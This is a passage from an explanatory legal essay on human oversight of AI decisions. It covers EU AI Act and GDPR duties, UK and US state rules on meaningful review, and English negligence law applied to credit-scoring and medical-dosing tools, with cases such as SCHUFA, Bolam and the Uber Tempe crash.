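In 2026, the EU softened a related duty in Article 4, which had required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires companies to take measures to support that understanding, but not to guarantee any individual's level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the training they need. A bank that offers all its staff a voluntary webinar may therefore satisfy Article 4 without having prepared its loan officers for Article 26.

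A deployer or provider that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for a large company, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A claimant may also try to use a breach in a claim for damages.

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates:

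- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with an Annex III purpose, such as credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard the EU has formally listed, its system is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated that month.

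The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggests that the standard will be more concrete than Article 14. The list has separate headings for awareness of automation bias, testing for automation bias, reaction time, overload, and situations where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. It also divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring.

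The testing requirement could matter most. If the final standard makes providers measure how often people follow wrong outputs, a provider will find it harder to rely on an instruction in the manual to stay alert. But DIN describes the document as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A provider's laboratory test would not show how often officers follow wrong outputs at a bank where they have hundreds of files to clear in a morning.

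### Denials that only a clinician may make

Some American states have a narrower and stricter duty, which allows only a specific kind of person to deny medical care.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The AI may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

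In the stroke case, a claims clerk who approved a refusal would not satisfy SB 1120, even if the clerk read the file carefully. A rehabilitation physician would be qualified, but would also have to look at more than the software's summary. The law specifies both who must review the decision and what they must consider, whereas Article 14 leaves most of this to the provider and deployer.

Other states' laws are worded differently, which changes how much influence the software may have. Under Nebraska's law, AI may not be the sole basis for a denial based on medical necessity, so an insurer could argue that a brief human check is a second basis. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and to exercise independent medical judgment,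 without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

None of these laws sets a minimum review time per file or requires the insurer to measure how often reviewers catch the software's errors. They also allow the software to influence the clinician, at least where it only makes recommendations. A physician who sees "refuse" before opening the record can anchor on it, as the radiologists in earlier experiments did.

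State law doesn't reach every patient either. Employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves are largely outside state insurance law, and federal standards displace most state rules for Medicare Advantage. But federal rules require a physician or other appropriate professional with expertise in the relevant field to review a Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The stroke patient may therefore have a right to a qualified reviewer under federal law even where California's law does not apply.

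### When human involvement is a way out

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by adding a person who makes the final decision. A stand-alone system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, and a credit score has the same purpose whether or not an officer confirms it. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot make a system low-risk.

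A person's role can indirectly affect whether a system counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system with an Annex III purpose if it performs one of four kinds of task, on the theory that such a system does not materially influence the outcome. The draft guidelines interpret all four narrowly.

| Exempt task | What could qualify | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking documents by how useful they are to the assessor |
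| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance | Recommending what to do in the particular case |

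The exemption for detecting patterns depends on "proper human review". An official first completes an assessment, and the software then flags it as different from similar cases. Before anyone changes the assessment, a person must give it a "meaningful and comprehensive" review that considers the software's finding together with everything that went into the original decision. The software's output must also include an explanation of the discrepancy, so that the reviewer has something to examine.

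Most scoring tools also fail because the exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their health, reliability or finances. Software that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan profiles that applicant, so the bank's supplier cannot use any of the four exemptions, however thorough the loan officers are.

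Under the draft, a provider also cannot split a scoring system into modules that each look minor and exempt them individually if together they materially influence decisions. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The European Commission explains in the general part of the draft that a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its sales material promotes those uses.

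Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission took comments until 23 July 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published by early December.

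Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but an example in the European Commission's draft excludes claims management, because checking whether a policy covers a claim differs from deciding whom to insure and at what price. On that reading, a private European insurer whose software recommended refusing the stroke patient's rehabilitation would have none of the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26. The exclusion is open to argument, since the draft elsewhere defines risk assessment as including decisions to "deny" or "deliver" insurance services. Software that decides eligibility for public healthcare on a public authority's behalf comes under a separate entry in Annex III.

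### The American exemption for reviewable advice

US medical-device law treats advice in nearly the opposite way to the AI Act. A system that recommends what to do in a particular case does not qualify for the AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks, but the 21st Century Cures Act can exempt such a system from device regulation because a clinician decides whether to follow its recommendation.

Software must meet four conditions to qualify:

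- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and monitoring devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or published guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to the patient.
- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

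The image condition excludes AI that reads mammograms, knee scans or chest X-rays, no matter how carefully a radiologist checks the result. A tool that reads a stroke patient's hospital record and recommends to her doctor that she receive intensive rehabilitation could qualify.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued revised guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The FDA expects the software or its labelling to explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data its developers used and how well it performed in testing, so that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. The clinician should also see which patient information the software relied on and which was missing. The FDA does not consider independent review realistic when an urgent decision leaves the clinician no time for it.

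The FDA also relaxed its expectation that exempt software offer a list of options, which it had set because a single answer invites the clinician to follow it. Under the revised guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is reasonable when the right treatment is obvious, but a clinician who sees only one option has less reason to consider others.

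The developer need only intend doctors to review the reasons, so the exemption still applies if they never do. The insurer's coverage software is probably outside device regulation under a separate exclusion in the same Act for administrative software, including software that determines eligibility for health benefits.

### A right not to be judged by a machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or a course of treatment would normally count.

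A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as medical records, so a European insurer would still have to comply with Article 22 even if the AI Act's oversight duties did not apply to it.

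Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". In guidance that predates the AI Act, European data protection authorities require human oversight to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Otherwise, any company could avoid Article 22 by having an employee click once to approve each decision. A company whose staff routinely apply automatic results, without any real influence on them, is still making solely automated decisions.

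The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

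The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was concerned that counting only the lender's step would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation of an automated decision and the lender could not give one without knowing how the score worked.

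The judgment shifts responsibility toward the companies that supply scores. A provider cannot assume that the involvement of its customer's employee makes a decision human, and its position depends on how that customer's staff behave, which it may not control. A credit agency therefore has good reason to ask lenders how they use its scores and to require genuine review in its contracts. The draft AI Act guidelines similarly treat an agency's credit-scoring system as high-risk even if another company uses the score to decide.

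The phrase "draws strongly" is imprecise. The court gave no percentage, and a lender's agreement with a score does not by itself prove that the lender relied on it. A lender that independently checks income, debts and employment may reach the same conclusion as the score nine times in ten. But one that refuses everyone below 500 points clearly draws strongly on the score, even if an officer signs each letter.

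Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, one of which would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The amendments were still under negotiation after the AI Omnibus entered into force in July 2026, according to White & Case.

### Three newer tests

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then rewrote this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not list what the human reviewer must know or do, but ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement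 count.

A company faces fewer restrictions if it fails the British test than if it fails the European one. Unless sensitive data is involved, a British company may generally make significant automated decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank with no real human review must therefore offer review to applicants who ask for it, while an EU bank in the same position must first show that a contract, a law or consent permits the automated decision at all.

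California's privacy regulator adopted a more detailed test in 2025. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Human involvement takes a system outside that definition only if the reviewer meets three requirements:

- They know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- They review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
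- They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

In California, a business is exempt from these rules if its human reviewers meet the standard. Otherwise, from 1 January 2027, it must notify people before using the technology, explain its use on request and usually let them opt out. In some cases, it can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

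The Californian test is easier to apply than the British one because an investigator can check each part separately. It also requires the reviewer to analyse the output and the other information, not just to be able to do so. But the test applies less widely than its wording suggests, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial or medical privacy law already covers, including much of what banks and health insurers hold. It will probably matter more to employers and landlords.

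Colorado avoids some of this difficulty by basing coverage on the software's influence. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and healthcare. A company therefore gains little by adding a passive reviewer at the end of the process, because the software still influences the outcome. After an adverse outcome, a person can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, to the extent commercially reasonable. But a company could argue that reviewing thousands of small decisions would cost too much to meet that standard.

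### A loan officer who agrees 99 percent of the time

Suppose a bank buys credit scores from an agency. Each week, a loan officer receives 1,000 applications, each with a recommendation based on the score. The officer spends 20 seconds on each application and confirms 990 of the recommendations. The officer has ten years' experience and full authority to change any result.

The 99 percent figure, like any low override rate, does not by itself show whether the officer meaningfully reviewed the applications. The 20 seconds are better evidence because they limit what the officer can have read. In that time, a person can read a score, an income and a list of debts, but not also three months of bank statements and a letter explaining that the applicant missed two payments while in hospital.

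Under the AI Act, the scoring system is high-risk with or without the officer. The agency, if it developed the system, could meet Article 14 by designing it so that a person can understand and override the score. The bank's position under Article 26 is weaker. The officer has competence and authority, but if the bank's targets leave only 20 seconds per file, a regulator could argue that the officer lacks the necessary support. A regulator could not make that argument until the duties apply in December 2027.

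Article 22 of the GDPR already applies. The officer's authority helps the bank, but the guidance also requires the reviewer to consider all the relevant data. If the bank statements were one click away and the officer almost never opened them, the review looks token and the refusals solely automated. The bank would then need a contract, consent or a law to justify them. The agency has a problem too, because a lender that confirms nearly every recommendation in seconds probably draws strongly on the agency's score.

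In Britain, the same facts would suggest that the officer is not meaningfully involved, especially since a credit score is a product of profiling. The bank could continue if it gave applicants the required information and a real chance to contest the result. Admitting that the decisions are automated and providing those safeguards would be safer than insisting that the officer makes the decisions.

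The officer understands the score and has the authority to change the result, which would satisfy two parts of California's test. The remaining part requires the officer to analyze the score and other relevant information, and 20 seconds is probably too short for that unless everything relevant fits on one screen. The bank may be exempt because of federal financial privacy law, but a large landlord who screened tenants in the same way probably would not be. Under Colorado's law, the score materially influences the decision however long the officer takes, so a refused applicant could ask for review.

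California's SB 1120 requires a physician who confirms an insurer's refusal of treatment to consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A record showing that the physician spent 20 seconds on a 200-page file would be strong evidence that they did not do so.

The officer needs about five and a half hours to spend 20 seconds on each of 1,000 files. The bank could instead have the officer examine 33 files for ten minutes each. If 300 of the recommendations are refusals, properly reviewing the 33 most doubtful ones would probably help more applicants than glancing at every file. But the other 267 refusals would then be openly automated, and in the EU the bank would need a legal basis for each of them. A bank that wants to avoid this requirement has a reason to keep the officer clicking through all 1,000 files.

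## Negligence: who is at fault when the reviewer misses the error

A company can comply with every rule on human review and still face a claim from someone its system has injured. If the claim is for negligence, the court asks whether somebody took too little care and whether that caused the injury. A breach of the rules may be evidence of carelessness, but the injured person still has to prove that the carelessness caused the injury.

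Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) gives a hypothetical case. A 69-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, for an irregular heartbeat. She mentions that she has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI tool that works out doses from blood tests wrongly recommends a higher dose, and her doctor approves it. A week later she is in hospital with a gut bleed that requires surgery and intensive care. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against negligence claims, fears that the doctor could bear the whole liability under current UK law, and wants developers to share it.

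The doctor in the original example is a GP. Suppose instead that the doctor works for an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, and that the trust bought the tool from a software company. The patient could sue the doctor as the reviewer, the trust as the employer and deployer, or the software company as the provider.

English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI. The fullest guide to how they might treat a reviewer's missed error is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published in July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement covers only unintended harm (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*). It does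 not bind any court, but English judges may well follow it because they have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*).

### Duty: who has to take care

The doctor owes the patient a duty of care with or without AI. As the doctor's employer, the trust can be vicariously liable only for a wrong committed by a person, and the UKJT concludes that an AI system cannot commit one because it is not a person in law. If the tool had changed the dose by itself, the trust could not have been vicariously liable for the tool's mistake. Because a doctor approved the dose, the patient can argue that the doctor was careless and that the trust must pay. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that the law treats this like any other mistake by an employee. An organisation that puts a human in the loop therefore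 gives the patient an additional way to sue it.

A hospital also owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which means that it can delegate the work but stays responsible for it. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the UKJT's example of a trust that buys a diagnostic tool. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care that the trust has undertaken to provide. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), this is likely to apply even if the trust was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The trust would owe the same duty with or without a human reviewer. But few deployers are in this position. The UKJT does not list a bank that refuses a loan, and its other examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and the duty of those who carry out dangerous work on roads.

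The software company has never dealt with the patient, so she has to show that it owed her a duty. In the UKJT's example of a tool that reads scans, the developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, to cause harm and to be difficult for radiologists to detect. The reviewer therefore protects the company best when the errors are easy to see. If the warfarin tool sometimes recommended ten times the normal dose, the company could reasonably expect a doctor to notice, but it has a weaker argument if the wrong dose looks like an ordinary one.

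The UKJT considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for harm that an AI causes while acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that much will depend on the system's autonomy and on the supervision that someone exercised "or should have" exercised, so a company would gain little by promising supervision and then neglecting it. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, Whittaker reports that the other company would usually not be liable for uses it could not foresee.

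### Breach: what a careful doctor would have done

English courts judge a doctor's care by a standard set in two cases. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital had given without a muscle relaxant or restraint. The hospital won because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the practice. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords clarified that the opinion must also have a logical basis.

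Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies these tests to doctors who follow an AI's advice. If an official body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed the tool, following its advice is reasonable at first sight, but the doctor must consider the tool's known limits and the individual patient. If the stakes are high and the advice comes without an intelligible reason, the doctor may have to investigate further. Relying on the advice is usually reasonable if an examination or laboratory test independently supports it, even if nobody can explain how the tool reached it.

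Diarrhoea and vomiting can strengthen the effect of warfarin. A doctor who knew the patient had these symptoms but raised the dose without asking whether the tool had taken them into account would struggle to find responsible colleagues to defend the decision. The doctor would have a better defence if the patient had never mentioned being ill and the blood tests seemed to support the new dose. The claim against the doctor could then fail even though the tool was wrong, and the patient would have to pursue someone else, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains.

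The UKJT warns that professionals who fail to oversee an AI's outputs risk a finding of negligence. A poor understanding of the tool also strengthens the case against them. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, tells clinicians in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision. Neither body specifies how thorough the check must be. A doctor who recalculated every dose from scratch would save no time by using the tool, but one who only confirmed that the screen showed a dose would not catch errors. The UKJT leaves the required level of checking to expert evidence about the particular profession, task and situation.

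Automation bias makes this standard harder to meet than it sounds, but *Bolam* would not necessarily excuse a doctor whose automation bias led them to follow wrong advice. The test is whether responsible doctors would accept the conduct as proper, and few would accept overlooking a relevant symptom, however often it happens. Courts also hold everyone in a profession to the same objective standard, so being unusually tired or trusting is no defence. A reviewer can therefore be negligent for a lapse that most people in the same position would have made.

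A doctor may also be negligent for rejecting the AI's advice or not using AI at all. The UKJT gives the example of a radiologist who chooses not to use a system that is effective at finding tumours, when that choice does not withstand logical analysis. Medical Protection complains that doctors therefore risk a claim both when they reject good advice and when they follow bad advice.

Berz argues that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI. In her view, such a duty could arise only if the tool is lawful to use, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Even then, a doctor could depart from the advice for a good reason. She objects to a broader duty mainly because an AI may outperform the average doctor without outperforming a particular doctor treating a particular patient. She cites the opposing view of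 Michael Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require the use of superior machines in some areas of diagnosis. Berz's objection is strongest when the AI is only slightly better than the average doctor. If a tool is right almost twice as often as doctors are, a doctor who overrules it without a specific reason will be hard to defend.

### The Hand formula and the cost of review

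Courts also consider what a precaution would have cost. American lawyers often express this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case that was itself about an absent human overseer. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The man whose job was to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is owed if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

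B < P × L

The court held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and reduced the owner's compensation for the sinking.

Berz points out that the formula is not part of English law. English judges weigh similar factors without numbers: the size of the risk, the seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions and the usefulness of the activity. The formula is still a good way to work out how much review the trust should have paid for.

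As with the escalation threshold, the trust has to compare the cost of a review with the expected loss it avoids. Suppose that 0.5 percent of the tool's recommendations are wrong, that a doctor's time costs £1 a minute, and that one in 20 wrong doses that reach a patient causes a bleed costing £200,000. Each wrong dose that reaches a patient then costs £10,000 on average. The table shows the effect of adding a reviewer and then of giving that reviewer more time.

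| Change | Catch rate | Extra cost per recommendation | Expected loss avoided | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no review to one minute | 0% to 30% | £1 | £15 | Yes |
| From one minute to four | 30% to 60% | £3 | £15 | Yes |
| From four minutes to ten | 60% to 65% | £6 | £2.50 | No |

Each change has to be judged separately. The last six minutes of a ten-minute review cost more than they save, even though the whole review costs £10 and avoids £32.50 of loss. A trust that allows one minute allows too little time. It can truthfully tell the court that a doctor checks every dose, but the patient can reply that spending another £3 would have doubled the number of errors the doctor caught.

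L is the patient's whole loss, so a trust that counted only the part it expected to pay could choose a shorter review and be negligent. The result also depends on how often the software is wrong. If the error rate were only 0.05 percent, the first minute of review would avoid £1.50 of loss at a cost of £1, but the next three minutes would avoid another £1.50 at a cost of £3. Reviewers who wrongly overrode correct outputs would reduce the benefit further. A trust could then argue that careful people would spend their money on something other than longer reviews.

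Berz objects that the formula fails when nobody can estimate the risk in an individual case, which is often true with an opaque AI. She also warns that a good average can hide a high risk to a small group, such as patients with rare conditions. But the trust can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors, and can check separately how the tool performs for patients who have recently been ill. If it has done neither, it has little basis for objecting that the figures are uncertain.

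### When the employer designs a bad review

A doctor who spends one minute on each recommendation can review 480 in an eight-hour day. If the trust set that pace, the patient can claim that the trust itself was negligent, whether or not she also claims against the doctor. She could make the same argument if the trust's system put the medical record several screens away, or if the trust gave no training on the tool's limits or ignored earlier reports of wrong doses.

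English courts have accepted similar claims against hospitals in cases that did not involve AI. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1989), a mother giving birth to twins waited too long for a specialist at a hospital split between two sites. The Court of Appeal found the authority negligent because its system for calling a specialist was inadequate. A review process that depends on a doctor noticing a rare error at the end of a day of 480 decisions seems open to the same criticism.

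The UKJT treats a failure to investigate an AI system before using it, or to make sure that users understand it, as an important factor. Mills & Reeve expect that poor training could lead to claims over the incorrect use of AI tools, much like existing claims over badly performed scans. Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine* predicts that claims against law firms will increasingly allege failures in how the firm supervised technology.

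The patient may need this argument because vicarious liability requires a negligent employee. A doctor who did as well as anyone could in one minute was not negligent, but the trust may have been negligent in allowing only a minute. The argument is also useful in the United States, where many doctors are independent contractors. According to AJMC (2026), American malpractice law generally places liability for negligence on physicians even when AI is involved. Hospitals may share that liability, depending on the facts, and vendors have limited exposure.

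### Causation: whether a better review would have helped

The patient must prove both that the trust was careless and that she would probably have escaped the injury if it had taken proper care. An AI system with a human reviewer complicates the second point, because she has to prove what a reviewer would have noticed.

In the example, the doctor catches 30 of every 100 errors in a one-minute review and would catch 60 in a four-minute review. The patient's wrong dose was one of the 70 that got through. A four-minute review would have caught 30 of those 70, or 43 percent. An English court requires a probability above 50 percent that proper care would have prevented the harm, so on these figures alone she loses, as does every other patient in her position, although the trust should clearly have paid the £3. A company can therefore run a careless and weak review and escape liability because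 the proper review would also have missed most of the errors that got through.

She may still succeed with evidence about her own case. If the record mentioned her illness in its first lines, and a doctor with four minutes would have opened it, she can show that a proper review would have caught this error. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for losing a less-than-even chance of recovery. Some other countries, including France, do compensate for the loss of a chance, so a French court might award her 43 percent of her £200,000 loss, or about £86,000.

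The UKJT describes another possible route, called material contribution to damage. When several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single injury, English law sometimes doesn't require proof that any one of them made the difference alone. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. The patient might use it if the software company had tested the tool badly, the trust had rushed the review and the doctor had ignored her symptoms. She would still have to prove that each defendant's carelessness contributed to the injury.

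In *Fairchild* (2002), where several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, the House of Lords went further and accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. Mandagere reports the UKJT's suggestion that the opacity of AI might lead courts to take this approach to causation. Berz is more doubtful because the Supreme Court has since confined *Fairchild* to narrow circumstances. She thinks any broad change would probably need legislation.

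Missing records can also help the patient. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels, so the Court of Appeal judged the worker's evidence generously and the employer's critically. The UKJT suggests that courts might do the same if a professional should have recorded a decision about an output's reliability but did not.

The software company will probably argue that the doctor's approval was the real cause of the injury. That argument is stronger if the doctor ignored an obvious warning than if they made a mistake the company could have predicted. A company that relies on doctors to check its tool's output can expect some of them to check badly. When a second person was careless in an ordinary way, English courts usually divide liability, and they find a complete break in causation only for more extreme conduct. The company cannot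 easily blame the tool's unpredictability either. The UKJT compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose actions do not usually relieve a careless adult of responsibility.

### Damage: who pays in the end

The reviewer's involvement may change how the defendants divide the patient's losses between them, but not the size of those losses. In England, as in some other places, the patient can collect the full amount from any one liable party, which must then seek the others' shares. NHS Resolution thinks patients are far more likely to sue the treating NHS organisation than the developer. That organisation would then have to recover money from the developer, which would point out that the organisation's own doctor had approved the dose.

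The trust can't reduce the patient's damages by arguing that its doctor missed the error. Contributory negligence reduces damages only when the injured person is partly to blame. The patient might lose part of her damages, for example, if she had ignored clear instructions about her dose.

The rule works differently when the deployer claims the loss. Suppose a bank loses £1 million on bad loans that an AI system recommended, and sues the system's provider in negligence. The bank's loan officers had noticed strange recommendations in the first week but kept approving them. The UKJT gives failing to intervene "when errors first emerged" as an example of contributory negligence, and thinks the defence is especially relevant to commercial users. If the court put 40 percent of the blame on the bank because its officers didn't intervene, the bank would recover £600,000 instead of £1 million.

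Human review can also increase a company's liability for defamation. Mishcon de Reya reports the UKJT's view that a company is more likely to count as the publisher of an AI's false statement if someone manually reviewed it first. But Whittaker notes that several common defences are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human has reviewed.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over a system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

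The best-known test of her idea is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator behind the wheel, was responsible for taking over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that Vasquez's phone had distracted her. If she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

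The NTSB also found serious faults at Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had reduced the crew from two people to one. Its managers could review recordings of the operators but rarely did, and the NTSB criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that develops when people monitor automation.

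In 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case only partly fits Elish's account, because Vasquez could have watched the road and braked, so she had more control than the term implies. But Uber had chosen a design that depended on one person staying alert for hours with almost nothing to do, and it rarely checked whether she was alert. A court applying the Hand formula could have asked whether a second operator's wages were less than the expected harm. No court had to decide this, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Uber paid the compensation, while only Vasquez faced a criminal penalty. Hospitals may divide responsibility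 similarly, with the trust paying the patient and the doctor answering to the professional regulator.

### The case for making one person responsible

Some people defend naming a responsible person, on the grounds that someone who expects to answer for an error has a reason to look for it. If everyone shares the responsibility, each person may leave the checking to someone else. On this view, prosecuting Vasquez was useful because it gave other safety operators a reason to put their phones away.

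Courts have applied this reasoning to lawyers who file documents citing cases that an AI made up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting document without checking the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000. The colleague had not used ChatGPT, but because he signed the document, he could not delegate the duty to check it to the lawyer who wrote it.

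In the English case of *Ayinde* (2025), a legal team cited five cases that did not exist when challenging a council's housing decision. Irwin Mitchell's *AI and professional negligence* attributes the false citations to unchecked AI output. The High Court held that the lawyers had failed in their duty to verify what they submitted. The barrister and the law centre that instructed her each had to pay £2,000 towards the other side's costs.

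In a later English case, a letter quoted a nonexistent statutory provision. According to SCC Online, a junior associate had taken the quotation from an AI tool, and neither the associate nor the supervisors checked it. The tool had displayed warnings to check its text. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) reports that the judge saw a serious lack of care and judgment rather than deliberate dishonesty.

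These penalties enforce duties to the court and the profession and are not damages for negligence, but they show when personal responsibility is fair. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes, knows what a real citation looks like and has full authority to delete a false one. The burden in the Hand formula is therefore tiny. Even so, the threat of a penalty does not stop every lapse, since English lawyers were still submitting invented law years after *Mata*.

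A doctor with one minute per patient cannot respond to the threat of liability in the same way, because more liability would not give the doctor another three minutes. It might instead lead the doctor to stop using a helpful tool, or to agree with its recommendations because agreement looks safer in the record.

### Fault that depends on real control

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar, proposes a way to separate the lawyer from the hurried doctor. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) reproduces the abstract of her article, which she posted in October 2026 and which compares the law of Spain and France. She argues that fault should depend on whether the reviewer had a material capacity to control the process, and on whether the reviewer used it. A signature does not prove either. She sets four conditions for effective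 control:

- access to the relevant information;
- a functional understanding of the system;
- a real possibility of contradicting it;
- effective power to intervene.

The lawyers in the citation cases met all four conditions but failed to use the control they had. The warfarin doctor had the formal power to change the dose but, with 480 recommendations a day, may have had no real chance to contradict the tool. Time affects at least the first and third conditions, though it is not listed separately.

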